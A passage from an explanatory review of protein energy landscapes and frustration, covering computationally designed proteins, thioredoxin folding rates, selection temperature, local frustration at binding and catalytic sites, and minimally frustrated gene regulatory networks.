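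However, both methods average over the whole sample, so a chain that moves among many compact, partly helical conformations can give much the same signal as one that settles into a single structure. The random libraries therefore show that collapse and local structure arise easily in random sequences, which fits the lattice result that collapse hardly depends on the sequence. They are weak evidence that random chains have funnels.

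### Proteins designed by computer

Designed proteins provide a cleaner control, because the designer knows exactly what the selection was for. David Baker's group began with an intermediate approach in the late 1990s. They randomised parts of two small proteins, protein L and the SH3 domain, and kept the variants that still folded to the native structure. For SH3, they used only five kinds of amino acid in the randomised positions. The variants folded at least as fast as the natural proteins. *Evolutionary Optimization of Protein Folding* notes that the SH3 variants kept the original contact order despite extensive changes in sequence.

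Scalley-Kim and Baker studied proteins whose entire sequences were designed by a computer program, RosettaDesign. The program starts with random amino acids on a fixed backbone. It changes one amino acid at a time, accepting or rejecting each change according to the energy of the native structure, and reaches a very low energy after about a million attempted changes. It never simulates folding or calculates the energy of any competing conformation.

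The table compares four natural proteins with their redesigned versions, with rates given per second. The midpoint rate is the rate at the concentration of denaturant (a chemical that unfolds proteins) where equal numbers of molecules are folded and unfolded, so comparing midpoint rates removes the effect of differences in stability.

| Protein | Stability, natural → redesigned (kT) | Folding rate, natural → redesigned | Midpoint rate, natural → redesigned |
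|---|---|---|---|
| Acylphosphatase | 9 → 9 | 0.2 → 22,000 | 0.0009 → 26 |
| Procarboxypeptidase | 5 → 20 | 408 → 51,000 | 35 → 14 |
| Protein L | 8 → 9 | 61 → 555 | 0.3 → 52 |
| SH3 domain | 7 → 2 | 57 → 6.8 | 1.6 → 16 |

Three of the four redesigned proteins folded faster than their natural counterparts. The exception, SH3, had lost most of its stability, but it too was faster at the folding midpoint. Selecting only for a low native energy was enough to produce fast folding, and the natural proteins evidently hadn't evolved to fold anywhere near their maximum speed.

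Scalley-Kim and Baker suggest that the designs fold faster because the program adds oily residues around the edges of the core, where they also stabilise partly folded conformations and so lower the folding barrier. In a cell, extra oily residues near the surface could make proteins stick together, so natural selection against sticking may have raised folding barriers as a side effect.

These four designs reused natural backbones, which evolution may have favoured because they are easy to fold. Top7 avoids this problem because its fold had not been seen in nature. Kuhlman, Dantas and colleagues designed this 93-residue protein in *Design of a Novel Globular Protein Fold with Atomic-Level Accuracy*, and its crystal structure matched the design to within 1.2 ångströms. It is stable by about 22 kT, far more than most natural proteins of its size.

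Top7 reaches its native state less simply than small natural proteins do. At high concentrations of denaturant, the unfolded population decayed as a single exponential. Below a certain concentration, it decayed in two phases, with rates of about 6 and 0.8 per second. Neither phase became faster when Scalley-Kim and Baker reduced the denaturant further, whereas small natural proteins normally fold faster with less denaturant. Quadrupling the protein concentration made no difference, which is evidence against clumping. The most likely cause is partly folded intermediates or traps, though a shift in the transition state or greater internal friction could also explain the result.

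A second study of Top7, *The highly cooperative folding of small naturally occurring proteins* (2007), found that the protein folds in at least three phases, has a non-native conformation that remains stable at equilibrium, and contains several fragments that are stable on their own. Most fragments of an ordinary small protein fall apart when separated from the rest, and this mutual dependence makes folding cooperative. The study concluded that cooperative folding and smooth landscapes are products of natural selection and do not follow automatically from having a unique stable structure.

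That conclusion rests heavily on one unusual protein, Top7. Its fragments and intermediates may be stable because the whole protein is so stable, whatever its evolutionary history. Scalley-Kim and Baker called their conclusions somewhat tentative because the few designed proteins differed so much from one another. α3D, another designed protein, also had unusual non-native contacts, though Q still described its folding well. Designing for native energy alone seems to produce a funnel reliably, but a smooth funnel only sometimes.

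### One family over four billion years

If evolution has kept frustration low throughout a protein family, its members should fold at similar rates, since they share a structure and so have folding barriers of similar height. They may still differ in stability. The ratio of the folding rate to the unfolding rate is exp(ΔG/kT), so the more stable members would have to unfold more slowly.

George Makhatadze and colleagues tested this in a 2017 study, "Evidence for the principle of minimal frustration in the evolution of protein folding landscapes". They compared fifteen versions of thioredoxin, an enzyme of about 110 residues found in all known cells. Eight came from living organisms, and seven were ancestral versions whose sequences they inferred statistically from modern relatives and then produced in the laboratory. All fifteen folded at similar rates, but their unfolding rates differed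 by up to three orders of magnitude. One version unfolded in seven seconds and another in six hours, according to RPI's *Proteins that can take the heat*.

In 2019, Gamiz-Arco, Risso and colleagues disputed the first of these findings in *Non-conservation of folding rates in the thioredoxin family*. They measured the folding rates of 14 modern bacterial thioredoxins, chosen to differ at five positions near a critical part of the enzyme. The rates varied about a hundredfold, with some proteins folding in minutes and others in about an hour. To make sure they were timing the appearance of native protein, they withdrew samples during folding and transferred them to strong denaturant. Native molecules unfold slowly in denaturant, while misfolded or partly folded ones unfold quickly, so the slow part of the signal gives the amount of native protein.

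Every thioredoxin has a proline at position 76, next to the active site, that must be in the less common of its two shapes, and waiting for it to switch delays folding. At position 74, the ancestral proteins have serine but the *E. coli* protein has glycine, which makes that stretch of chain more flexible and slows folding about tenfold. When Gamiz-Arco and colleagues replaced the proline with alanine, the *E. coli* protein and two ancestors, some 2.5 and 4 billion years old, all folded much faster and at similar rates, but the enzyme worked less well.

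The two studies disagree about whether the overall folding rate is conserved, but the alanine experiment partly supports the 2017 argument. Apart from one bottleneck, which the enzyme needs for its function, these three proteins fold at similar rates despite differing at 40 to 50 positions. A shared structure doesn't guarantee similar folding rates in every family. Three neighbouring domains of the protein spectrin have almost the same structure and stability, yet one folds and unfolds about a thousand times as fast as the other two.

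Gamiz-Arco and colleagues attribute the slowdown to evolutionary decay, like the loss of sight in cave animals. The first proteins had to fold without help. Modern cells contain chaperones, which help other proteins fold, so a mutation that slows unassisted folding does the organism little harm and selection does not remove it.

Slow unfolding may matter more to a cell, because each time a protein unfolds, enzymes can digest it or it can stick to other proteins. *Selection for Protein Kinetic Stability Connects Denaturation Temperatures to Organismal Temperatures* uses a simple model to show that selection for slow unfolding can raise a protein's melting temperature many degrees above the temperature at which its organism lives. But slow unfolding is not itself a sign of low frustration. *Conservation of kinetic stability but not the unfolding mechanism* compares transthyretin, a human transport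 protein, with a related bacterial enzyme that also resists unfolding, although its structure is much more frustrated.

### Selection temperature

A protein family also holds statistical evidence of how strongly selection has favoured low native energies. Suppose selection and mutation have reached a balance in which a sequence appears with probability proportional to exp(−E_N/T_sel), where E_N is the sequence's energy in the family's native structure. T_sel, the selection temperature, reflects the strength of selection and is not a physical temperature. A low value means that nearly all surviving sequences have low native energies, and a very high value means that native energy hardly affects which sequences survive.

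T_sel can be converted into the ratio Tf/Tg. For a random sequence, the family's native structure is just another compact conformation, so its energy follows the usual bell curve with mean Ē and standard deviation ΔE. Weighting that curve by exp(−E_N/T_sel) shifts its peak to

E_N = Ē − ΔE²/T_sel,

by the same calculation that gave a chain's typical energy at temperature T. The native depth is therefore δE = ΔE²/T_sel. Combining this with the earlier results δE = S₀·(Tf + Tg²/Tf) and ΔE² = 2S₀·Tg² gives

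Tf/Tg = √(2Tf/T_sel − 1).

The ratio is 1 when T_sel equals Tf, and it increases as T_sel falls.

In 2014 Faruck Morcos, José Onuchic, Peter Wolynes and their colleagues estimated T_sel for eight protein families, each with more than 4,500 known sequences. For each family they fitted a statistical model with a term for every amino acid at every position and for every pair of amino acids at every pair of positions. The logarithm of a sequence's probability in this model corresponds to −E_N/T_sel, plus a constant. They estimated T_sel by comparing the scale of these log probabilities with that of energies calculated from a physical model of the protein.

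As an invented example, suppose that raising the native energy by 10 kilojoules per mole lowers the logarithm of the probability by 6.3. Dividing 10 by 6.3 and by the gas constant (0.0083 kilojoules per mole per kelvin) gives a T_sel of about 190 K. If the protein's folding temperature is 340 K, then Tf/Tg is √(680/190 − 1), or 1.6, the same as the estimate from the motions of unfolded chains.

The estimated selection temperatures of real protein families were well below their folding temperatures. According to R&D World, the researchers concluded that proteins are constrained to keep funnel-shaped landscapes as they evolve. In *Characterizing Evolutionary and Physical Energy Landscapes of Evolving, Devolving, and Random Sequences*, Jaafari, Schafer and Morcos extended the list to proteins with many different functions and again found selection temperatures below those at which organisms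 live. They also calculated energies for pseudogenes, former genes that have lost their function and accumulate mutations freely. The further a pseudogene had decayed, the less stable its protein would be, so continuing selection seems necessary to keep native energy low.

The absolute value of T_sel is less certain than the finding that it is low. T_sel depends on the physical energy model, and an error in that model's energy scale changes it proportionally. Related sequences also resemble one another because of common descent, which can look like selection in the statistical model. Even an exact T_sel would measure only how strongly evolution favours low native energy, not whether the reason is stability, folding speed or something else that depends on that energy.

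### Funnels that evolve under noise

A simulation can separate these reasons, because the researcher decides what counts as fitness. Sakata, Hukushima and Kaneko (2008), in *Funnel landscape and mutational robustness as a result of evolution*, simulated the evolution of a small spin system. It has 15 spins, and every pair interacts. The interaction J_ij between spins i and j is either +1, which favours alignment, or −1, which favours opposition. The energy is

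E = −(1/√N)·Σ J_ij·S_i·S_j,

where N is the number of spins and the sum covers all pairs. The spins correspond to a protein's conformation and the interactions to its sequence. Mutation flips the sign of an interaction.

Three of the spins are targets, and fitness is the probability that all three point the same way at thermal equilibrium. Without any interactions, this probability would be one quarter. The model has two independent temperatures. T_S sets the thermal noise in the spins, and T_J controls selection. When T_J is low, fitter sets of interactions are nearly always selected.

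Sakata and colleagues looked at triangles of spins to find where frustration remained. Two target spins and one other spin form an unfrustrated triangle if the targets favour alignment with each other and the third spin pulls both in the same direction. With strong selection, the outcome depended on the noise.

| Thermal noise during evolution | Target spins align? | Frustration |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | Remains around the targets |
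| Intermediate | Yes | Almost none around the targets, but usually some among the other spins |
| High | Rarely | Remains |

At low noise, the target arrangement needs only a slight energy advantage to be occupied almost all the time. Many frustrated sets of interactions provide that advantage, so selection doesn't favor unfrustrated ones over them. Somewhat stronger noise disrupts the target arrangement when the interactions are frustrated, so only interactions that consistently support it still give high fitness. At very high noise, no set of interactions can maintain the target arrangement, so there are no fitness differences for selection to act on.

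The researchers then simulated all the evolved systems from random arrangements at the same very low temperature. Those that had evolved at a T_S of 0.001 often got stuck with the targets misaligned, while those that had evolved at a T_S of 2.0 quickly reached the target arrangement from almost any start, as systems with a funneled landscape do. The systems that had evolved at 2.0 also kept their full fitness until the share of flipped interactions passed a threshold, whereas the fitness of those that had evolved at 0.001 fell rapidly with mutation.

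Fitness in this model did not depend on how fast the spins relaxed. Sakata and colleagues calculated it at equilibrium, using a simulation method that helps the spins escape from traps, so a slow system could score as well as a fast one. Selection for a stable target under noise produced the funnels, and fast relaxation came with them. This is the clearest demonstration that selection for stability can produce a funnel without selection for folding.

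The model differs greatly from a protein, though. Only three spins affect fitness, while most of a protein's residues have to reach their correct positions. The intermediate range still appeared when the researchers added target spins or used up to 30 spins in total, but fitness within it fell as the number of target spins rose. In a longer companion paper, *A statistical-mechanical study of evolution of robustness in noisy environment* (2009), they expect landscapes of this type to be common in biological evolution. They also point out the landscape can stay rugged far from the target. A protein's landscape could similarly be smooth near the native state and rough elsewhere.

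### Designability

Suitable sequences would be easier for evolution to find if some structures each suited very many of them. The designability of a structure is the number of sequences that have it as their single lowest-energy conformation. *Fuzziness and Frustration in the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding* notes that many sequences can be minimally frustrated for the same structure, which is why proteins come in families.

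In 1996, Hao Li, Robert Helling, Chao Tang and Ned Wingreen measured the designability of folds, meaning the number of sequences that have a given fold as their only lowest-energy one, for 27-bead lattice chains with two types of bead. For each of the 2²⁷ sequences, about 134 million, they found the lowest energy among 51,704 possible cube-shaped folds. Fewer than 5 per cent of the sequences had only one lowest-energy fold. The most designable fold had 3,794 sequences, while several thousand folds had none. Sequences of the most designable folds also tended to have a larger energy gap between their lowest-energy fold and the next, and mutations were less likely to change their structure.

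A population that drifts at random through sequence space would therefore come across highly designable structures far more often than others. Its proteins would tend to have large gaps even without selection between structures. However, the gap in this study is between cubes, which is only a rough substitute for the stability gap.

Real folds may differ from arbitrary ones in a related way. In *Is Evolution an Algorithm?*, Negri (2022) applied local entropy, a measure from the theory of neural networks that counts the good solutions close to a given one. For a protein, it counts low-energy conformations around the native state. Natural proteins had higher local entropy than random decoy structures. In lattice models, native structures with high local entropy had contacts between beads that were closer together along the chain, and they folded faster when only native contacts were attractive.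 This links easy folding to the choice of structure as well as sequence.

For a fixed structure, sequences with less frustration are rarer. According to the formula for random sequences, with an entropy of 24, about 2,800 times as many sequences reach a Tf/Tg of 1.6 as reach 2. Most mutations available to a protein at 1.6 raise its native energy, so if the protein already folds and works well enough, the population drifts back toward the minimum stability needed to survive selection. A finite selection temperature describes this balance between selection and the greater number of frustrated sequences.

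### Stability, folding and numbers

Selection for stability probably accounts for most of the low frustration in natural proteins. Since Tg hardly depends on the order of the residues, the main way to raise Tf/Tg is to lower the energy of the native state, which also makes the protein more stable. RosettaDesign and the spin simulation both selected for stability alone and produced systems that reached their target quickly.

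Evolution can favour stable proteins without selecting for stability directly. A protein usually has to be folded to bind its partner, so selection for binding also favours folding. Biologists call a trait that arises as a by-product in this way a spandrel. *Protein folding and binding can emerge as evolutionary spandrels through structural coupling* (2014) finds that either trait can arise from selection for the other.

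Selection seems to do little to speed up folding once a protein folds fast enough. A chain that takes too long may be digested or clump with other chains, but many proteins fold much more slowly than their structures allow. The designed protein Top7 suggests that selection also acts against partly folded forms that could stick to other molecules. This would make folding more cooperative and remove traps that can remain even when the native energy is low. It may also explain why a single coordinate describes the folding of small natural proteins so well, but testing this would take many more designed proteins with new folds and ordinary stability.

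This is feasible because there are so many possible sequences that even if only a tiny fraction fold well, their number is enormous. Designability may also have biased evolution toward structures that are easy to fold. Neither explains why a particular protein keeps folding well as mutations accumulate, and the decay of pseudogenes indicates that it would not do so without selection.

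## The frustration that remains in proteins and what it does

Selection does not remove every conflict from a protein. Mutations keep adding new ones, which can persist if they reduce stability only slightly. The ratio Tf/Tg summarizes frustration across the whole chain, but it does not show where the remaining conflicts are in the folded structure or whether the protein needs them to work.

### Frustration at a single contact

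In a triangle of spins, each pair is either satisfied or not, so the frustrated pair is easy to identify. Contacts in a protein have a continuous range of energies, and a weak contact is not necessarily a frustrated one. *Localizing frustration in native proteins and protein assemblies* (Ferreiro, Hegler and colleagues, 2007) therefore compares each native contact with others that could have taken its place.

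They start with the known structure and pick two residues that touch. A computer replaces both with amino acids drawn at random, in the proportions found in that protein, and recalculates the energy of the whole molecule. It does this 1,000 times, and the altered versions are called decoys. The local frustration index of the contact is

index = (mean decoy energy − native energy) / (standard deviation of the decoy energies).

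A positive index means the native pair is more favourable than the average replacement. Contacts with an index above 0.78 count as minimally frustrated, those below −1 as highly frustrated, and the rest as neutral.

In an invented example, the decoys at one position have a mean energy of −2 kilojoules per mole and a standard deviation of 2.5. If the native pair is two oily residues with an energy of −6, the index is (−2 + 6)/2.5 = 1.6, and the contact is minimally frustrated. Two positively charged residues with an energy of +2 would have an index of −1.6 and be highly frustrated. A pair with an energy of −3 would have an index of 0.4 and be neutral.

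Ferreiro and colleagues derived the upper cut-off by requiring that Tf exceed Tg for a single pair of residues. They took the entropy of each residue in a compact, unfolded chain to be about 0.6, or 1.2 for the pair. In the approximate formula, which drops the term Tg/Tf, a Tf/Tg of 1 then requires an index of √(1.2/2), or about 0.77. The full formula would require an index twice as high, so the cut-off is lenient. Ferreiro and colleagues also tried a stricter cut-off, based on a Tf/Tg of 1.6, and the results changed only mildly.

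This version of the index is called mutational, because only the amino acids change. A second version, called configurational, also varies the distance between the two residues and the density of their surroundings. Its decoys resemble the contacts a chain would form in other compact conformations.

### How much conflict remains

Ferreiro and colleagues calculated the index for every native contact in 314 protein domains. The last row of the table gives the shares expected if native pairs were no better than random ones and decoy energies followed a bell curve.

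| Contacts | Minimally frustrated | Neutral | Highly frustrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, mutational index | 48% | 46% | 6% |
| Through a water molecule, mutational index | 26% | 61% | 13% |
| All, mutational index | About 40% | About 50% | About 10% |
| All, configurational index | 35% | 55% | 10% |
| Random pairs | 22% | 62% | 16% |

*Frustration In Physiology And Molecular Medicine* (Parra, Komives and colleagues, 2025) still gives the typical shares of contacts as 40 per cent minimally frustrated, 50 per cent neutral and 10 per cent highly frustrated. Natural proteins have nearly twice as many minimally frustrated contacts as expected by chance, but only about a third fewer highly frustrated ones.

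A modest advantage at each contact is enough because the advantages add up. Suppose that a protein has 100 contacts, each on average half a standard deviation lower in energy than its decoys. The total advantage is then 50 times the standard deviation of a single contact. If the contacts vary independently, the total for random pairs has a standard deviation only √100, or 10, times that of a single contact, so the native structure is five standard deviations below the average. A landscape can therefore be a funnel even if half of the contacts are neutral and some are unfavourable.

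The energy function used in this survey was tuned with the help of energy landscape theory, so it might exaggerate how unfrustrated native structures are. *Surveying biomolecular frustration at atomic resolution* repeated the analysis with Rosetta, an energy function that represents every atom and was not built around the idea of a funnel. It also found that minimally frustrated contacts formed a connected network through the core and that highly frustrated ones gathered at the surface. The two methods agreed less well at the interfaces between proteins, where Rosetta classed 14 per cent of contacts as minimally frustrated, compared with 26 per cent for the older function. Rosetta probably gave the lower figure because it handles contacts through water poorly.

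### Where the conflicts are

To study binding, Ferreiro and colleagues analysed each partner in known two-protein complexes on its own. Highly frustrated contacts were closer to the residues that touch the partner than to the rest of the surface. When the researchers put the partner back, frustration fell in about 25 per cent of the contacts near the binding site and rose in about 7 per cent. A surface that suits a partner can be unfavourable when exposed to water. *Surveying biomolecular frustration at atomic resolution* reports a similar change for ligands, the smaller molecules that proteins bind. In a set of more than 700 proteins, the binding pockets were largely frustrated when empty and had many more minimally frustrated contacts when the ligand was present.

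Enzymes show a similar pattern. In *Local frustration around enzyme active sites*, Freiberger, Guzovsky and colleagues examined 907 enzymes whose catalytic residues are known from experiments. Highly frustrated contacts were unusually common around these residues, whether buried or exposed, but not around randomly chosen residues. Laboratory work is consistent with this, since mutations at catalytic sites often make an enzyme more stable, whereas mutations elsewhere usually make it less stable.

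The excess largely disappears with the configurational index, and in some enzyme classes the catalytic residues' own contacts do not show it even with the mutational index. Freiberger and colleagues conclude that the conflict comes mainly from the identity of the residues. The reaction requires particular amino acids in places where others would suit the fold better.

The third group of sites is involved in allostery, in which a molecule that binds at one place changes how the protein behaves at another. *Surveying biomolecular frustration at atomic resolution* compared pairs of structures of allosteric proteins in different states. Highly frustrated contacts were unusually common within 5 ångströms of the residues that moved. Parra and colleagues report that frustrated regions in the blood-clotting enzyme thrombin match those with slow motions, which are linked to catalysis, but not those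 that move within nanoseconds.

The regulating molecule may bind far from the active site. In thrombin, the regulator appears to engage frustrated contacts where it binds, and the minimally frustrated core then transmits the change in motion to the active site. Parra and colleagues also describe a study of kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules. It found that cancer mutations may raise frustration in a kinase's inactive state and lower it in the active state, which would help switch the enzyme on. But not all allostery depends on local frustration. Some symmetrical assemblies can switch between states without it because their subunits can pack together in several equally good ways.

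Most of these results are averages over many proteins, so a frustrated patch on a single protein may have no function. The usual energy function also covers only the twenty amino acids and leaves out bound metal ions. In calmodulin, which binds calcium, the negatively charged residues that hold the calcium therefore appear highly frustrated. That frustration is real when the site is empty, but the calculation would be misleading for a protein whose metal ion never leaves.

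### A binding site that complicates folding

Im7 is an 87-residue bacterial protein that neutralises the toxin colicin E7. A surface patch that includes tyrosines 55 and 56 is highly frustrated when the protein is alone. The patch is part of the region that binds the toxin, and binding relieves the frustration.

The same patch affects how Im7 folds. The chain passes through an intermediate that non-native contacts stabilise, and Hegler, Weinkam and Wolynes (2008), in *The spectrum of biomolecular states and motions*, attribute this intermediate to the remaining frustration. Non-native contacts hardly affected the order of events in most of the fast-folding proteins that Best and colleagues studied, but Im7 shows that a binding site can make folding less simple. Both the frustrated residues and their high frustration are conserved in related proteins.

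Frustration of this kind can also make a protein need help to fold. Parra and colleagues describe experiments on a green fluorescent protein that folds with help from the bacterial chaperone GroEL. Mutations that reduced this dependence lowered frustration at positions where it had been high, while those that increased the dependence added frustration at positions where it had been low.

### What a folding coordinate leaves out

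A model based only on native contacts can describe partial unfolding as well as folding. When one was used to predict which parts of cytochrome c unfold most easily, the results closely matched hydrogen-exchange measurements by Englander's group. Hegler and colleagues, who made the predictions, argue that the pattern of native contacts determines the low-energy states of most natural proteins more than frustration does.

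A frustrated region can exchange one set of mediocre contacts for another with little increase in energy and without unfolding. A model that leaves out non-native attraction will miss such states. In an extreme case, the designed protein GA88 has a second, completely different fold close in energy to its native one, and a few mutations can make the second fold more stable. The fraction of contacts a chain shares with one of these folds is a poor measure of how close it is to the other.

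Q can miss a small rearrangement that matters to a protein's function. Adenylate kinase, which transfers phosphate between the molecules that carry energy in the cell, alternates between an open and a closed shape. In the closed shape, the interfaces between its domains have many highly frustrated contacts, which may help it open. To use invented numbers, if the closed shape had 600 native contacts and opening broke 12 of them, Q would fall by only 0.02, which is easily lost among the thermal fluctuations of a folded protein. A free-energy curve along Q could then give the correct folding rate but show only one folded valley, even though the enzyme has two working shapes.

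Parra and colleagues describe a simulation that tracked the frustration of each residue as the protein IκBα folded. IκBα binds and inhibits NFκB, a protein that switches on genes in response to stress. The researchers grouped residues whose frustration changed in similar ways, and six of the seven groups changed sharply at one of two folding transitions. At each transition, residues that make contacts within IκBα became less frustrated, while residues that bind NFκB became more frustrated. Both transitions can be identified from Q, which rises as the chain folds, but Q does not distinguish the two kinds of residue. Describing binding as well as folding would require adding at least a list of the frustrated sites.

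### Leftover conflict or functional conflict

Some or all of this frustration could be left over from random mutations that the protein tolerates and selection never removed, as Ferreiro and colleagues noted. The balance between mutation and selection makes some leftover conflict likely. It would tend to collect at the surface, where residues have fewer neighbours and a poor contact usually does less harm, so the concentration of frustration there is weak evidence of function. The higher frustration at binding sites than on the rest of the surface, and at catalytic residues than at random ones, is better evidence.

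Comparing related proteins provides a more direct test. If a conflict has no function, mutations should remove it from some members of a family and create new ones elsewhere. If the protein needs it, the conflict should remain at the same position. Freiberger, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues (2023), in *Local energetic frustration conservation in protein families and superfamilies*, align the sequences of a family and find the share pᵢ of its members in each of the three frustration classes at every position. The conservation score is

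score = H_max − H, with H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

H measures how mixed the classes are, and H_max is its value for the typical shares of 40, 50 and 10 per cent, about 1.36. If a position is highly frustrated in 18 of 20 relatives and neutral in the other two, H is 0.47 and the score is 0.89. If the relatives are split evenly between those two classes, the score is 0.36. The researchers treat a position as conserved if its score is above 0.5.

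In 21 mammalian haemoglobins, which contain two kinds of chain, they found 12 conserved highly frustrated positions in the α chain and 8 in the β chain. Only two positions were common to both chains. Many of the others are at contacts between chains or help the protein switch between its oxygen-binding states. The FrustraEvo website describes a similar analysis of 31 β-lactamases, bacterial enzymes that break down penicillin and related antibiotics. The conserved highly frustrated positions there include two catalytic residues, a lysine and a glutamate, and five residues outside the catalytic site. Parra and colleagues link these five to functions such as recognising the antibiotic.

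Conservation alone does not rule out the neutral explanation, because close relatives can share a conflict by inheriting it. Mammalian haemoglobins have had less time to diverge than many protein families. The evidence from KRAS, a human signalling protein that binds the nucleotide GTP, is stronger. The lysine at position 117, which helps to hold the nucleotide, is highly frustrated and conserved in its family. In experiments that measured the effects of mutations throughout KRAS, most changes to this lysine made the protein more stable, so many mutations could have removed the conflict, yet it has persisted. The same lysine also forms highly frustrated contacts in three related subfamilies that have diverged widely.

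Frustration can also disappear when a function does. At position 40 of the globin alignment, reconstructed ancestral proteins have a highly frustrated lysine, which the α chain of haemoglobin has kept. Myoglobin, which works as a single chain and does not need the position for binding other chains, has a minimally frustrated leucine there instead. The ancestral structures are computer predictions, so this evidence is less direct than the KRAS experiments. The lysine seems to be older than the split between myoglobin and haemoglobin. It may have begun as a harmless conflict and become useful for binding only later, in which case the neutral explanation would account for its origin but not for why it remains.

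Some protein families do not support the functional explanation. Freiberger and colleagues found no conserved highly frustrated positions in SH3 or PDZ domains, both of which bind other proteins, and earlier work found none in ankyrin repeat proteins. Freiberger and colleagues suggest that family members bind different partners in different ways, so their frustrated sites do not line up. This is plausible, but leftover conflicts with no function would produce the same result. Distinguishing the two explanations would require measuring whether removing a frustrated contact weakens binding in individual members of these families.

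## Low frustration and simple behaviour in gene networks

Energy landscape theory uses little of the physics of chains, and the evolving spins that Sakata and colleagues simulated had no chain. If the argument holds generally, other evolved systems with many interacting parts should also combine low frustration with simple behaviour. Parra and colleagues extend the idea to the gene networks that control cells, citing a 2003 paper by Masaki Sasai and Wolynes.

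An animal's cells have nearly the same genes, and a cell's type depends on which of them are active. Some genes code for transcription factors, proteins that raise or lower the activity of other genes, and these influences form a gene regulatory network. A large network usually has a huge number of stable activity patterns, yet animals have far fewer cell types. Tripathi, Kessler and Levine (2020), in *Biological Networks Regulating Cell Fate Choice Are Minimally Frustrated*, compare this puzzle to Levinthal's paradox.

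### Frustration in a signed network

Their model treats each gene i as on (sᵢ = +1) or off (sᵢ = −1). The number Jᵢⱼ is +1 if gene j activates gene i, −1 if it inhibits it, and 0 if it has no direct effect. At each step, the model picks a gene at random and adds up its inputs, Σ Jᵢⱼ·sⱼ. The gene turns on if the sum is positive, turns off if it is negative, and stays the same if it is zero. A state is stable if no gene would change.

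An edge between two genes is frustrated when Jᵢⱼ·sᵢ·sⱼ is negative, for example when an activator is on but its target is off. A state's frustration is the fraction of the network's edges that are frustrated in it, so measuring it doesn't require a comparison with decoys, unlike measuring frustration in protein contacts.

Suppose that gene A activates B, B activates C, and A inhibits C.

| A, B, C | Frustrated edges | Frustration | Stable? |
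|---|---|---|---|
| on, on, on | A–C | 1/3 | Yes |
| on, on, off | B–C | 1/3 | Yes |
| on, off, off | A–B | 1/3 | No |
| on, off, on | All three | 1 | No |

The four states with A off mirror these and have the same frustration. This network therefore has four stable states, and none of its states has a frustration below 1/3. If A activated C instead, C's two inputs would agree. Only two stable states would remain, all on and all off, both with zero frustration.

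The same reasoning applies to larger networks. If no edge is frustrated in some state, the genes can be split into those that are on and those that are off. Every activating edge then joins two genes in the same group, and every inhibiting edge joins genes in different groups. Reversing the labels in the second group, so that +1 means off, makes all the edges activating. The network then resembles an iron magnet, whose average spin is a good order parameter.

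Unlike interactions in a magnet, gene regulation can be asymmetric, since one gene can regulate another without being regulated by it in the same way. If A activates B while B inhibits A, one of the two edges is frustrated in every state and the pair never settles. A gene network has no true energy that must fall, so low frustration is a property of its wiring and is not evidence of an energy funnel.

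### Biological networks compared with random ones

Tripathi and colleagues took five networks from the literature, each controlling a choice between two cell types. A node in these networks is usually a gene but can be another regulator, such as a small RNA molecule. Two of the networks, with 26 and 72 nodes, cover the epithelial–mesenchymal transition (EMT), in which cells joined in sheets become loose and mobile. Another controls whether embryonic stem cells differentiate.

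Each biological network was compared with 500 random networks that had the same numbers of activating and inhibiting edges and the same number of edges into and out of each node. Most stable states of the biological networks were about as frustrated as those of the random networks. But each biological network also had some stable states with much lower frustration, and simulations started from random states usually ended in one of these.

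The low-frustration states fell into two clusters. In the larger EMT network, one had the gene activity of epithelial cells and the other that of mesenchymal cells. Two opposite clusters are weak evidence in themselves, because in this model the mirror image of any stable state is also stable. The stronger evidence is that there was only one such pair and that it matched the known cell types. States with high frustration mixed the markers of both types, as some cancer cells do, and became more common when the researchers added noise or mutated the network.

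Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2009), in *Identification of a Topological Characteristic Responsible for the Biological Robustness*, used a stricter comparison for the networks that control cell division in two kinds of yeast. They measured conflict by checking whether the different paths from one gene to another agree in sign. Each yeast network ranked in roughly the lowest 1 per cent for conflict among a million random networks that could produce the same cycle of gene activity. Networks with more conflict can therefore produce the same cycle, at least in an on–off model. In more detailed models, networks with less conflict tended to work over a wider range of reaction rates, which may be why evolution favoured them. *Complex versus Complicated Systems Biology, Universality versus Detailed Modelling* (2026) likewise attributes the low-dimensional behaviour of simulated, evolved gene networks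 to selection for robustness.

### One principal component

Real genes are not simply on or off. In 2022, Tripathi, Kessler and Levine, in *Minimal frustration underlies the usefulness of incomplete regulatory network models in biology*, replaced the on–off rule with a differential equation for each gene's activity yᵢ:

dyᵢ/dt = gᵢ·∏ H(yⱼ) − kᵢ·yᵢ.

Here gᵢ is the basic production rate and kᵢ is the rate of breakdown. The product covers all the regulators of gene i. Each factor H is 1 when the regulator is absent and rises (for an activator) or falls (for an inhibitor) toward a limit as the regulator's activity passes a threshold. With two parameters per node and three per edge, the EMT network of 26 nodes and 100 edges has 352 parameters, most of them unknown. The researchers therefore drew many random sets of parameters and collected the steady states from every set.

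They summarised these states with principal component analysis. The first principal component, PC1, is the weighted sum of gene activities along which the states differ most. PC1 accounted for most of the variance in the biological networks and much less in random networks. Hari, Harlapur and colleagues (2025) report in *Low dimensionality of phenotypic space as an emergent property of coordinated teams* that PC1 accounted for nearly 90 per cent of the variance in an EMT network with 22 nodes, compared with about 40 per cent in random versions. Reaching 90 per cent in the random versions took between 7 and 13 components.

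PC1 is a more limited measure than Q is for a protein. It distinguishes the steady states that a network reaches with different parameters, but it does not track how a cell moves between states, and neither study used it to predict how fast cells switch.

Tripathi and colleagues also simulated evolution, starting from random networks. Selecting for low frustration raised PC1's share of the variance, and selecting for a high PC1 share lowered frustration. They concluded that the two properties are equivalent.

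The equivalence cannot hold for every network, because low frustration gives one-dimensional behaviour only if the network is also connected densely enough. For example, two separate groups of genes, each free of conflict, can be on or off independently, so their combined behaviour has two dimensions even though no edge is frustrated. Hari and colleagues found a similar effect in artificial networks of 20 nodes. They divided the nodes into two teams, with only activation within each team and only inhibition between them, so the wiring had no conflict. PC1's share was still low when few of the possible edges were present, and it levelled off only when about a quarter of them were.

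Such behaviour is not typical of published models either. Hari and colleagues simulated 70 networks from a public collection that covers signalling and metabolism as well as cell types. Only about 10 per cent had strong teams and a correspondingly high PC1 share.

### Why incomplete models work

Published gene networks leave out many regulators and interactions, yet models based on them often make useful predictions. To find out why, Tripathi and colleagues removed nodes or edges at random from the 26-node EMT network, keeping eight marker genes for comparison. Two reduced networks, one with 18 nodes and 65 edges and the other with 24 nodes and 52 edges, had much the same pattern of marker gene activity as the full network and responded in much the same way to the loss of individual genes. When they removed too much, for example leaving only 16 edges, the reduced network no longer behaved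 like the full one.

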